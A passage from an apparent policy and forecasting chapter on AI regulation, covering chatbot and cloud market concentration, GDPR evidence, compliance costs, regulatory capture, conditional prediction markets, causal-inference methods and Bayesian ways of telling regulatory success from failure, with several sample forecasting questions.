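The best data for 2026 covers consumer chatbots. Similarweb, an analytics company, estimates how often people visit each chatbot's website, and Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives the shares for September. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports very different shares from Graphite, a marketing agency that also uses Similarweb's data but adds mobile apps. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, gives a third set, which counts the people in the United States who use each mobile app daily.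 Squaring the shares gives these results:

| What is counted | Period | Three largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, worldwide | September 2026 | ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25.0%, Claude 9.6% | About 3,920 |
| Website and mobile app sessions, worldwide | July to September 2026 | ChatGPT 81.4%, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5% | About 6,720 |
| Daily mobile app users, United States | January 2026 | ChatGPT 45.3%, Gemini 25.1%, Grok 15.2% | 2,900 to 3,100 |

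Most people would call all three of these the chatbot market. The first count leaves out apps, and Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* points out that it also leaves out AI built into other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Windows.

Graphite's count of AI sessions includes apps, but its result for Gemini is odd. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) gives the total for September as 76 billion. Gemini's 5% share would be about 3.8 billion sessions, or roughly five that month for each of the more than 750 million people who were using its app in late 2025. ChatGPT would have had about 50 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Either Gemini's users use it unusually little, or the count misses much of what they do on Android phones.

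The level of the index is therefore unreliable, but all three measures show that ChatGPT's lead has shrunk. The index for website visits was about 5,380 in October 2025, so it fell by more than a quarter in eleven months. Graphite's figures imply that ChatGPT's share of sessions fell from about 89% to 81% in a year. Among American app users, its share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026.

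None of this shows that small companies are doing well. The combined share of website visits going to DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity fell from 11.4% in October 2025 to 8.1% in September 2026. The largest gain went to Google, which can steer people to Gemini through Android and its search engine, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) notes. A forecaster who saw only the falling index might have wrongly concluded that the market was opening up to newcomers.

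Cloud computing, which AI companies rent to train and run their models, is much less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Adding the smaller shares from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives an index of about 1,400. SpaceX, with xAI, had 3% and Anthropic 2%. Both entered the top ten for the first time, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). But only about a third of the revenue comes from AI services, so the market for AI computing could be more concentrated than the index suggests.

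The index for chips depends on whether it includes those Google designs for its own data centres. Leaving them out makes Nvidia's share look larger. Rules for frontier developers most directly affect the market for paid access to models, which other companies use to build their own products. This market is the hardest to measure because website traffic doesn't include it.

### What happened after the GDPR?

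The best evidence on whether digital regulation concentrates a market comes from the EU's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between websites and vendors.

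One week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites were using about 15% fewer vendors. The vendor concentration index had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171, because websites mostly kept the big vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one, 99% kept Google's. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the index were both back to about where they started. The main exception was advertising, where the index was still 6% higher than before the law. The GDPR's effect on concentration may have faded because websites relaxed when nobody was punished, as regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also had no clean control group, so they put more trust in the sudden change in May than in the slow recovery.

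*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found a rise in concentration. Websites with audiences outside the EU cut their links to vendors too, even though the law didn't cover them.

The evidence on innovation is weaker. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so they believe the law also kept out apps that would have succeeded.

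Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, had no similar drop. The timing also fits poorly with Janßen and colleagues' theory, in which weak apps leave when the law takes effect and not before. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in one day in March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect.

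The GDPR therefore probably removed far fewer than a third of all apps. A survey in the same paper is better evidence that the GDPR removed some, because Google's purge doesn't explain the developers' answers. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

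### What carries over to AI?

The vendor market became more concentrated because of choices made by its customers, the websites. They seem to have kept the suppliers that looked safest because they worried about their own liability. An employer that screens job applicants with AI will have its own legal duties from December 2027, and it could replace a small supplier with Microsoft for the same reason, even if the small supplier complies with every rule.

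Johnson and colleagues found that websites with few EU visitors cut more vendors than websites with many or none. They suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue. The AI Act may create a similar incentive because its fines also depend on worldwide revenue. A company with few European customers would risk a lot by staying in the EU and lose little by leaving.

The GDPR differs from AI regulation in other ways. It restricted the personal data that advertising vendors depend on, whereas the strictest AI rules apply to the largest developers and mostly require testing and disclosure. A website can also drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, which is why most of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the deadline. An employer with a three-year software contract will take much longer to drop one. Any effect of the AI Act on concentration would probably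 appear more slowly than the GDPR's and last longer.

### New firms, open models and late launches

A simple way to measure entry is to count the independent companies whose best model scores within a fixed distance of the leader on a public benchmark. If the number rises from five to eight, new companies can still reach the frontier. But a forecaster should also check where those companies offer their models, because a Chinese company that reaches the frontier without offering anything in Europe doesn't show that European rules are easy to comply with.

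Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers an alternative to the largest companies. Their lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The lag can also shrink because the leading companies slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, so it should be reported together with how fast the best closed models are improving.

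A short lag is good news on the innovation view because cheap copies of a new ability arrive quickly. On the risk-prevention view, it may be the most worrying number in this chapter, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

Late launches in the EU are easier to count, but it is hard to tell which law caused them. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to EU iPhones only the following spring, and it blamed the Digital Markets Act. This explanation is plausible because European Mac users could have the features in October, and that law didn't cover the Mac's operating system. However, Apple was also fighting the Commission over the law and had a reason to blame it. The AI Act can't have been the main cause, since most of its duties hadn't begun to apply.

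A product can also disappear from Europe because of rules made elsewhere, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. A record of delays should therefore list the release dates in the US, the EU and Britain, and the reason the company gave. EU law is a likely cause if a product reaches Britain on time but the EU four months late. A delay in both places may have another cause, such as the time needed for translation.

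### What does compliance cost?

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend up to €330,000 to set one up. That maximum is 16.5% of annual revenue for a company with €2 million in revenue, and 0.03% for one with €1 billion.

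These were forecasts, and the actual costs will be hard to measure. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their costs to lawmakers, and they tend to include work they would have done anyway. A supplier of medical software probably had a quality management system long before the AI Act, so only the changes to that system are a cost of the law. A good survey would ask for the additional hours and fees caused by the law, publish the results by company size, and include companies that had dropped a product.

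Lawmakers can exempt small firms. California, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $490 million then has a reason to delay growth or sell itself to a larger rival, which would increase concentration. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) borrows an alternative from bank regulation. For models that developers use internally, it proposes scaling safeguards to a model's computing power, autonomy and reach, and sparing small and open-source projects from heavy compliance. It sets a minimum value for reach so that a powerful but isolated model is not treated as harmless.

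Exemptions may help less than lawmakers expect if customers behave as websites did in 2018. An employer could regard an exempt start-up as a supplier that nobody has checked. The start-up would then have to produce the same documents as its large competitors to win the contract, even though the law exempts it.

### Has the industry captured the regulator?

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that capture by powerful AI firms was among the top concerns of the foreign policy experts they surveyed. The usual evidence for capture is lobbying money, staff who move between companies and regulators, and large companies' support for a bill.

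Companies spend most on lobbying when a law threatens them, so spending can rise because a regulator is strict. Lobbying also sometimes fails. Many technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, for example, but the Senate rejected it.

Staff moves between regulators and AI companies are also ambiguous evidence of capture. The AI Office needs people who can test a frontier model, and most of them have worked for a frontier developer. A move from the regulator to a company whose case the official has just closed is more worrying. The evidence of capture would be stronger if officials who later joined a company had treated it more leniently than their colleagues did.

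A large company may support a bill because it will hurt smaller rivals, because it could head off a stricter one, or because the company's leaders think the bill is right. Suppose a captured bill has an 80% chance of public support from at least one leading developer, and an ordinary bill has a 50% chance. If a bill seemed 50% likely to be captured, such support would raise that probability to only 62%.

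The changes OpenAI requested to strengthen SB 53 would add duties for OpenAI and its largest competitors. They would do little to start-ups if the revenue threshold stayed where it is, so the request is a poor example of a company using the law to keep newcomers out. OpenAI could still have wanted goodwill after the attack on Hugging Face. Better evidence of a company using the law against rivals would be a clause that it asked for in writing, that lawmakers adopted in nearly the same words, and that burdens its rivals more than itself. Even that wouldn't be proof, because a clause that benefits a company can also be good policy.

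### Would the market have concentrated anyway?

Training costs would concentrate frontier AI development in a few firms even without regulation, which is the biggest problem with blaming regulation for that concentration. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive run would go from $100 million to $1.4 billion in three years. If compliance cost $10 million in both years (an invented figure), it would fall from 10% of the cost of the run to less than 1%, and it would matter little to a company that couldn't afford the run anyway.

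Costs don't make concentration certain either. Of Brandt and Segal's experts, 46% expect frontier AI to be in a few hands by 2035 and 54% expect it to be in many. But a rise in concentration among frontier developers would be very weak evidence that regulation entrenches large firms. Regulation is a much more plausible cause in markets where companies build products on other developers' models. A start-up that builds recruitment software on such a model doesn't pay for training, so legal costs can take up a large part of its budget. If AI rules entrench large firms, they will probably do so in these markets first.

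On the innovation view, rising concentration is usually a bad sign, but less so if prices keep falling, because three companies that compete hard can serve customers better than ten that don't.

People with the risk-prevention view have reasons to want fewer developers. The AI Office could watch three companies much more closely than thirty, and a company with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. But if almost everyone uses the same model, one flaw affects almost everyone at once, and a government that depends on the model may not dare to switch it off.

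Someone with the accountability view would ask whether the remaining companies can still be held accountable. A large company is easy to find and can afford to compensate the people it harms. But it can also afford years of appeals, and its customers may have no other supplier.

### Two questions about markets

The first question, about late launches, covers EU law as a whole because outsiders often can't tell which law caused a delay. If a Yes has a 35% chance when EU rules are seriously slowing innovation and a 10% chance when they aren't, someone who thought it 50% likely that the rules are seriously slowing innovation should move to 78% after a Yes and 42% after a No.

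> Will more than a quarter of the flagship models that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI release in the United States in 2027 still be unavailable in the EU 30 days later? A flagship is a general-purpose model that the company describes at release as its most capable so far. The 30 days start on the first day any member of the US public can use the model. A model is available in the EU once members of the public in at least 20 member states can use it through the company's own website, app or developer service. Free and paid access both count. The count excludes any model that a US government order or request keeps out of the EU, and the question is void if fewer than five models remain. The answer comes from the companies' websites and public web archives as of 28 February 2028.

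The second question applies the GDPR study's method to recruitment software, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Britain is the comparison because its employers can buy from many of the same suppliers, but the AI Act doesn't cover most of their hiring. Suppliers that leave both markets would hide some of the effect, as websites outside the EU did in 2018. If the chance of a Yes is 30% when the rules entrench large suppliers and 10% when they don't, a Yes would raise a 50% belief in entrenchment to 75%, and a No would lower it to 44%.

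> Between November 2027 and November 2028, will the concentration index for recruitment software rise by at least 5 percentage points more among EU employers than among UK ones? A research team named before the question opens will randomly choose 3,000 EU employers and 3,000 UK employers from company registers, each with at least 50 employees and a careers page. In both months the team will record which supplier's software receives job applications through each page, leaving out employers that built their own. A supplier's share is its percentage of the employers in that region whose supplier the team can identify in both months. Suppliers under common ownership count as one. The index is the sum of the squared shares. The question compares the index's percentage change in each region, so a rise from 800 to 880 counts as 10%. The answer comes from the team's published data. The question is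 void if the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to recruitment systems on 2 December 2027, or if the team has not published its data by 31 March 2029.

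## Can forecasts show that regulation caused an outcome?

Comparing EU employers with British ones is a way to estimate what would have happened without the AI Act. Every claim that a law worked depends on a counterfactual like this, which nobody can observe. If AI causes no disaster by 2030, the rules may have prevented one, people may have been lucky, or the danger may never have existed.

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Of 1,000 possible worlds, half are dangerous and half are calm. A certain law cuts the risk of an AI disaster from 20% to 12% in a dangerous world and from 2% to 1% in a calm one. Legislators have some idea which kind of world they live in, so they pass the law in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the calm ones.

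| | Worlds | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with the law | 400 | 48 |
| Calm, with the law | 100 | 1 |
| Dangerous, without the law | 100 | 20 |
| Calm, without the law | 400 | 8 |

Disasters occur in 49 of the 500 worlds with the law (9.8%) and 28 of the 500 without it (5.6%). A forecaster who knew all these numbers, but not which kind of world she lived in, would give those percentages as her conditional forecasts. A reader could wrongly conclude from them that she thinks the law causes disasters.

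The law lowers the risk in both kinds of world. There would be 65 disasters if all 1,000 worlds had it and 110 if none did, so it cuts the average risk from 11% to 6.5%. The conditional forecasts make the law look harmful because it passes more often in dangerous worlds. Four in five worlds with the law are dangerous, compared with one in five without it.

With the same numbers, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the law prevented one. Of the 500 worlds with the law, 451 have no disaster. If the law never causes a disaster itself, it prevented one in only 33 of those 451. Another 320 were dangerous and 98 were calm, but none of these would have had a disaster without the law either. Someone in a world without a disaster who said the law had prevented one would be right only about 7% of the time, even though the law is well worth having.

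Statisticians write P(disaster | law) for the chance of a disaster given that the law passes, and P(disaster | do(law)) for the chance if someone imposed the law regardless of circumstances. The two can differ even when lawmakers aren't reacting to danger. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, philh (2024) imagines an act that raises the chance of a boom in Crocs sales from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study and signs the act only if the correct figure is 10%. The forecast conditional on the act passing is therefore 10%, but if the act were imposed without a study, the chance of a boom would average 9%.

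### Betting on a law before it passes

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the results of a decision before anyone makes it. He later called the version for governments "futarchy". For an AI law, traders could buy two contracts that each pay $1 if a disaster happens by 2030. Trades in one contract count only if the law passes, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back on the contract whose condition isn't met. In the example above, well-informed traders would pay about 10 cents for the contract that counts if the law passes and 6 cents for the other, so legislators could read the prices as a reason to reject a good law.

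*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, makes this objection using a real market from that year. Traders betting internet points put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat during 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and more likely to take other risks.

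The objection is older than that post. Hanson listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, and Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described a society that makes a wrong decision because of it. The disagreement is about how much this bias matters.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund all bets on the other. If traders will find out which way B lands before the market closes, a contract on B has almost no risk, because if B always lands tails, its price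 will collapse and buyers will get a refund. Traders should therefore pay nearly $1 for it, although A is more likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, and traders bid B far above A.

Dynomight offers a proof that changing the payouts can't fix this. Suppose two traders agree about what will happen if a bet stands but disagree about what would happen in cases where the market cancels it. They will pay the same price for the bet, so no one can tell from the price which of them is right.

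In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased, but only when new information arrives after traders set the prices and before the decision is made. In Bailey's experiment the closing prices were sound, because by then traders knew which kind of coin B was. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example in which biased prices lead a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He built it as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare overall.

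Hanson's answer is fairly convincing for a company board that can announce a date for its decision and keep to it. Legislators negotiate for months and may hear secret briefings about dangerous models during that time, so the order he warns about is usual for an AI law. Dynomight also sees some value in conditional markets, and would treat them like any other correlation, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically.

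### What the repairs cost

Hanson's main fix is to make the market price reflect the state of the world just before the decision. He would open the market shortly before the vote and let people with inside information trade. If the date of the vote is unknown, a market could open before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. For an AI law, this would mean officials trading on confidential test results, and a legislator could vote for whichever outcome paid off her bets. A forecast made just before the vote also comes too late to help anyone draft the law.

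Forecasters could instead give separate estimates for each state of the world. In the example this solves the problem, because the forecasts would be 20% and 12% for a dangerous world and 2% and 1% for a calm one. But real legislators react to many things at once. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether there was a serious incident in the past year, make 1,024 combinations, and each needs two forecasts. The facts must also date from before the vote, because holding constant something the law changes, such as how much testing companies do, would hide part of the law's effect.

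Randomising some decisions is the most reliable fix, but also the hardest to accept. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely. On 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Hanson would randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, which he thinks is much less harmful than adopting changes nobody wanted. But a legislature that did this would sometimes have to reject a law it believed would save lives.

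A reader asked Hanson whether the bets would have to depend on the random rejection itself, and the example suggests that they would. Rejecting 5% of the laws at random blocks 25 of the 500, and the risk in those 25 worlds is 16.4%. The risk where the law passes is 9.8%, so this comparison correctly shows that the law helps. But if the "no law" contract also covers the 500 worlds whose legislators never wanted the law, its average risk is 6.1%, which is below 9.8%, and the law still looks harmful.

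Traders have little reason to do research when their bets so rarely stand. One solution, suggested in the discussion of *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, is to run 1,000 markets, choose one at random, and let only that one count, at much higher stakes. That might suit an organisation with a thousand similar decisions to make, but parliaments don't pass nearly that many AI laws.

Hanson has also suggested letting bets stand only when a vote is so close that chance practically decides it. That way, nobody has to deliberately decide a law at random. But this rule would have cancelled every bet on the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws. A law that barely passes may also differ from other laws, for example because its opponents expect to repeal it soon.

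A regulator can randomise more easily than a parliament can. Suppose the AI Office wants to inspect 40 providers of ordinary general-purpose models but has staff for only 20 a year. It could choose the first 20 by lot, then compare the two groups before inspecting the rest. The public would lose almost no protection, because 20 providers would have to wait anyway. This wouldn't suit frontier developers, because there are too few of them to compare and their inspections shouldn't wait a year.

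### Asking experts for the effect itself

Researchers can also tell survey respondents to ignore why a policy might pass. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

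Respondents forecast the American economy with none of six policies in place, and then with each one adopted alone by the end of 2026. They had to set aside the political and other conditions under which a policy might be adopted. This table shows the median economist's estimates of the policies' effects for 2030, in percentage points.

| Policy | Annual GDP growth | Share of adults in the labour force | Economists in favour |
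|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 0 | −2 | 37.4% |
| A federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% |
| A tax on heavy electricity use for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% |
| A guaranteed job for any adult who wants one | 0 | +1 | 13.7% |

The instruction to judge policies in isolation mattered because some respondents thought a universal basic income would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly. The median economist expected growth of 3% a year to 2030 with rapid progress and none of the policies, compared with 2.5% overall. An ordinary conditional forecast could therefore have shown faster growth with a basic income than without one, even though the same economists thought the policy itself would add nothing to growth.

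None of the six policies is a safety law. The electricity tax is the closest, because it falls on the largest AI users. It would charge $50 per megawatt-hour on use above 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, which adds about 38% to the average American price. Some economists expected it to push data centres abroad, while others thought it would barely matter. The median forecast of zero effect on GDP is mildly reassuring on the innovation view. But GDP is a very blunt measure of harm to AI developers, because a tax could make one company lose a year's lead without visibly affecting the national economy.

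Nobody will be able to score these estimates properly, because if Congress passes the tax, no one will see the 2030 economy without it. The estimates are useful for showing what informed people believe about how a policy works, but they aren't evidence that it works.

A survey about an AI safety law could collect both kinds of forecast. Forecasters would first estimate the risk of a disaster if the law passes and if it fails in the normal way, and then estimate both risks again as if a coin toss decided. The forecaster in the example would first answer 9.8% if the law passes and 5.6% if it fails. For the coin toss, she would answer 6.5% if it passes and 11% if it fails. Readers could tell from all four numbers that she thinks the law works, and that she would take its normal passage as a sign of greater danger.

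### Comparing dates, companies and places

Estimates of a law's effect become checkable when events supply something close to an experiment. The AI Act supplies one through its start dates. Providers of general-purpose models released in the EU since August 2025 already have to publish a summary of their training data, but they have until August 2027 to do so for older models.

Suppose the share of older models with a summary rises from 20% to 70% between May and November 2027, while the share of newer models with one rises from 75% to 80%. The usual estimate of the deadline's effect is the difference between the two changes, 50 − 5, or 45 percentage points. This assumes that without the deadline both shares would have risen by the same amount. Companies that publish early make the effect look smaller than it is. Older models that companies retire instead of documenting drop out of the count,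 which could bias the estimate either way.

> Between 1 May and 1 November 2027, will the share of older general-purpose AI models with a public training-data summary rise by at least 30 percentage points more than the share of newer ones? Older models were first offered in the EU from 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025, and newer models from 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026. A research team named before the question opens will list the models and check on both dates whether each provider's website has a summary that follows the Commission's template. Only models available in the EU on both dates count. The answer comes from the team's published data. The question is void if either group has fewer than 15 models, if the EU postpones the August 2027 deadline, or if the team has not published its data by 31 March 2028.

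A question might have a 60% chance of resolving Yes if the law is driving disclosure and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who started out 50% confident that the law is driving disclosure would then be 86% confident after a Yes and 31% confident after a No.

Researchers can also compare those just above a legal threshold with those just below it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Karger and colleagues cite an example from an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The programme has a minimum age, so researchers could compare people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. They found that help of this kind shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000.

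Unlike people, who can't choose their age, an AI company can keep its revenue or training compute below a threshold, so the companies on each side may differ in more than their legal duties. There are also very few companies on each side. If six of eight companies just above a threshold use outside testers and four of eight just below it do, the difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −21 to +71. Even a precise result would apply only to companies near the threshold, and the frontier developers are far above it.

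Researchers can use synthetic control to study a law in a single state. They look for a weighted mix of other states that closely matched the state before the law, then use that mix to estimate what would have happened without the law. Economists did this for California's 1988 tobacco programme, using a mix made up mostly of Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person each year than the estimate for California without the programme.

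The method could work for a state law on AI in hiring. Suppose a state's rate of discrimination complaints used to match a mix of 60% of state A's rate and 40% of state B's. If A later has 10 complaints per 100,000 workers and B has 20, the synthetic state has 14. A real rate of 11 would suggest that the law prevented three complaints per 100,000 workers. (The law could also have made people more or less willing to complain, so researchers would want a second measure, such as the results of sending matched test applications.)

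### When one product serves every jurisdiction

Utah was a useful comparison for California's tobacco tax because the tax didn't raise cigarette prices in Utah. But a frontier model is usually the same product in both states. If a developer improves its security to comply with California's AI law, people in Utah get the improvement too, so comparing the two states would show no effect, however large the improvement was.

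Companies often apply the strictest rules everywhere because separate versions cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. They may also be unable to apply a rule only to the people it covers. The American order of June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to switch off its models for everyone.

If the carried-over part of a law's effect is known, the size of the error is easy to work out:

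measured difference = true effect × (1 − share carried over)

Suppose the AI Act cuts serious incidents in the EU from 50 to 40 per million users, and companies extend 80% of that improvement to the rest of the world, where the rate falls from 50 to 42. Comparing the EU with other countries would then show a benefit of 2 incidents per million users instead of 10. Comparing the EU before and after the law would include all 10, along with the effects of everything else that changed in those years, including better models and more cautious customers.

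The comparison can also overstate the law's benefit. If developers respond to the Act by moving risky tests out of Europe, incidents might fall from 50 to 45 in the EU and rise from 50 to 55 elsewhere. The comparison would show a benefit of 10, although the world had become no safer (assuming equal numbers of users in both places). On the risk-prevention view, the law would have failed, because a severe accident anywhere could hurt people everywhere. Researchers should therefore report the change in each place as well as the difference between the two changes.

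Comparing places works best for AI that companies sell or configure locally, such as hiring software, or for suppliers that operate in only one market. For frontier developers, comparing a company's required disclosures with its voluntary ones is more promising than comparing countries.

Internal documents may be even better evidence. If a memo shows that managers delayed a launch because a test required by law had failed, we can tell what the law did in that case without a synthetic Europe. Companies will prefer to release memos that make them look good, so a regulator or court should choose which ones to read. California's attorney general, who is already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, could ask OpenAI for its internal discussions of SB 53 from before and after the law took effect.

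## Which combinations of outcomes tell success from failure?

An internal memo can show why one company delayed a launch, but judging a whole regime takes several kinds of evidence. Almost any single outcome, such as a year without fines or a rise in reported incidents, could occur whether the regime is succeeding or failing in some way.

Foreign policy analysts have a similar difficulty. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that Philip Tetlock, a political scientist, and J. Peter Scoblic, a prediction expert, find scenarios often too broad to be useful and single forecasts too narrow. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes their solution, which is to write clusters of questions whose answers show early which of several imagined futures is developing.

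### One success and four failures

For AI regulation, the imagined futures could be working regulation and four kinds of failure: a law that exists only on paper, overreach, capture by the large firms already in the market, and rules aimed at the wrong risk. The table's entries are illustrative guesses at what someone would see under each pattern after three or four years.

| Pattern | Enforcement | Coverage | Incidents | Company conduct | Competition |
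|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working regulation | Inspections, and penalties for serious breaches | Most of the riskiest models, few harmless ones | Reports rise at first; severe harm per hour of use falls | Bad test results delay or change releases | New firms still enter |
| Law on paper only | Letters and guidance, almost no decisions | Broad in the statute, with many models missing in practice | Victims and journalists find out first | New documents, same releases | Little change |
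| Overreach | Many penalties for minor breaches | Many harmless models | Severe harm doesn't fall | Late launches and dropped products at firms of all sizes | Fewer small firms |
| Capture by incumbents | Strict with small firms, lenient with large ones | Exemptions that suit the largest firms | Large firms' incidents stay confidential | Large firms comply with little effort | The largest firms gain |
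| Wrong risk | Active, but only on the risk the law names | Misses the models that do the most harm | The named harm falls and others rise | Real changes, on the named risk only | No clear direction |

Regulation that works and a law that is rarely enforced can both go years without a fine, but an independent search for breaches distinguishes them. Suppose a serious breach becomes public, and a working regulator has an 80% chance of punishing it within two years, compared with 10% for a regulator that rarely enforces the law. If two years pass without a penalty, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, and a 50% probability that regulation is working falls to 18%.

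Overreach and capture can both drive out small firms, so telling them apart also requires checking whether the largest firms launch on time. If they launch late too, the cause is probably overreach. If they launch on time and the regulator punishes small firms for things it overlooks at large ones, capture is more likely.

Failure is hardest to tell from success when rules target the wrong risk, because the regulator may be busy and companies may really have changed. The second measure has to be a harm that the law doesn't cover. If complaints about biased hiring software halve while break-ins by AI agents double, enforcement statistics for hiring software won't show the rise in break-ins.

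### What would a large fine mean?

Grouping the four failures together as "failing" causes trouble because they make different outcomes likely. In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that regulation is working and 15% for each failure. After each outcome, she multiplies the probability of each of the five patterns by the chance of that outcome under that pattern, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

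| Pattern | At the start | Chance of a large fine | After a large fine | Chance that large firms launch on time | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working regulation | 40% | 40% | 44% | 90% | 53% |
| Law on paper only | 15% | 5% | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| Overreach | 15% | 70% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| Capture by incumbents | 15% | 20% | 8% | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong risk | 15% | 40% | 17% | 85% | 19% |

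The fine raises her probability that the regulation is working by only four percentage points. It almost rules out a law that exists only on paper, but it makes overreach nearly twice as likely. The timely launches then make overreach less likely, so the most likely alternative to working regulation is that the law targets the wrong risk. Her next question should therefore be about harms the law doesn't cover, because she would learn little from another question about fines.

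A fine should therefore count as good news for someone who thinks the law is most likely to fail by being too weak, and as bad news for someone who mainly fears overreach.

### Three facts or one?

The calculation above assumed that the two outcomes were independent within each pattern: once we know which pattern is true, learning about the fine tells us nothing more about the launches. If three outcomes are independent in this sense and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply. Someone who starts at even odds moves to

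1:1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8:1

or a probability of 89%. But suppose the three outcomes are a fine against one company, news reports of the fine, and a campaign group's statement that enforcement has improved because of it. These are one fact seen three times. The ratio is still 2, and the probability is only 67%.

Real indicators usually fall between these extremes. The best way to allow for this is to estimate each ratio given the outcomes already known. Suppose the Commission has fined a company, and a forecaster is considering whether it will also order the company to fix its model. Given the fine, she might put the chance of an order at 90% if regulation is succeeding and 75% if it is failing. The order then has a ratio of 1.2, even if its ratio by itself would have been 2. If the third outcome has a ratio of 1.1 given the first two, the combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 2.6, and her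 probability is 73%.

A rougher method is to group the questions by what could decide them. A single Commission case against OpenAI could settle three questions, about fines, corrective measures and investigations, so together they should count for little more than one. A forecaster could treat them as, say, one and a half independent outcomes, which gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The one and a half is a guess, but 2.8 would be much closer to the truth than 8, the figure for three independent outcomes.

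Forecasters can also judge combinations directly. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how various events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, they would multiply it by:

- 13.4 if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of things such as voting or their own bank accounts
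- 1.9 if an expert panel concluded that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be cheap and feasible
- 23.2 if AI caused more than a million deaths and the world's response did little to reduce the risk
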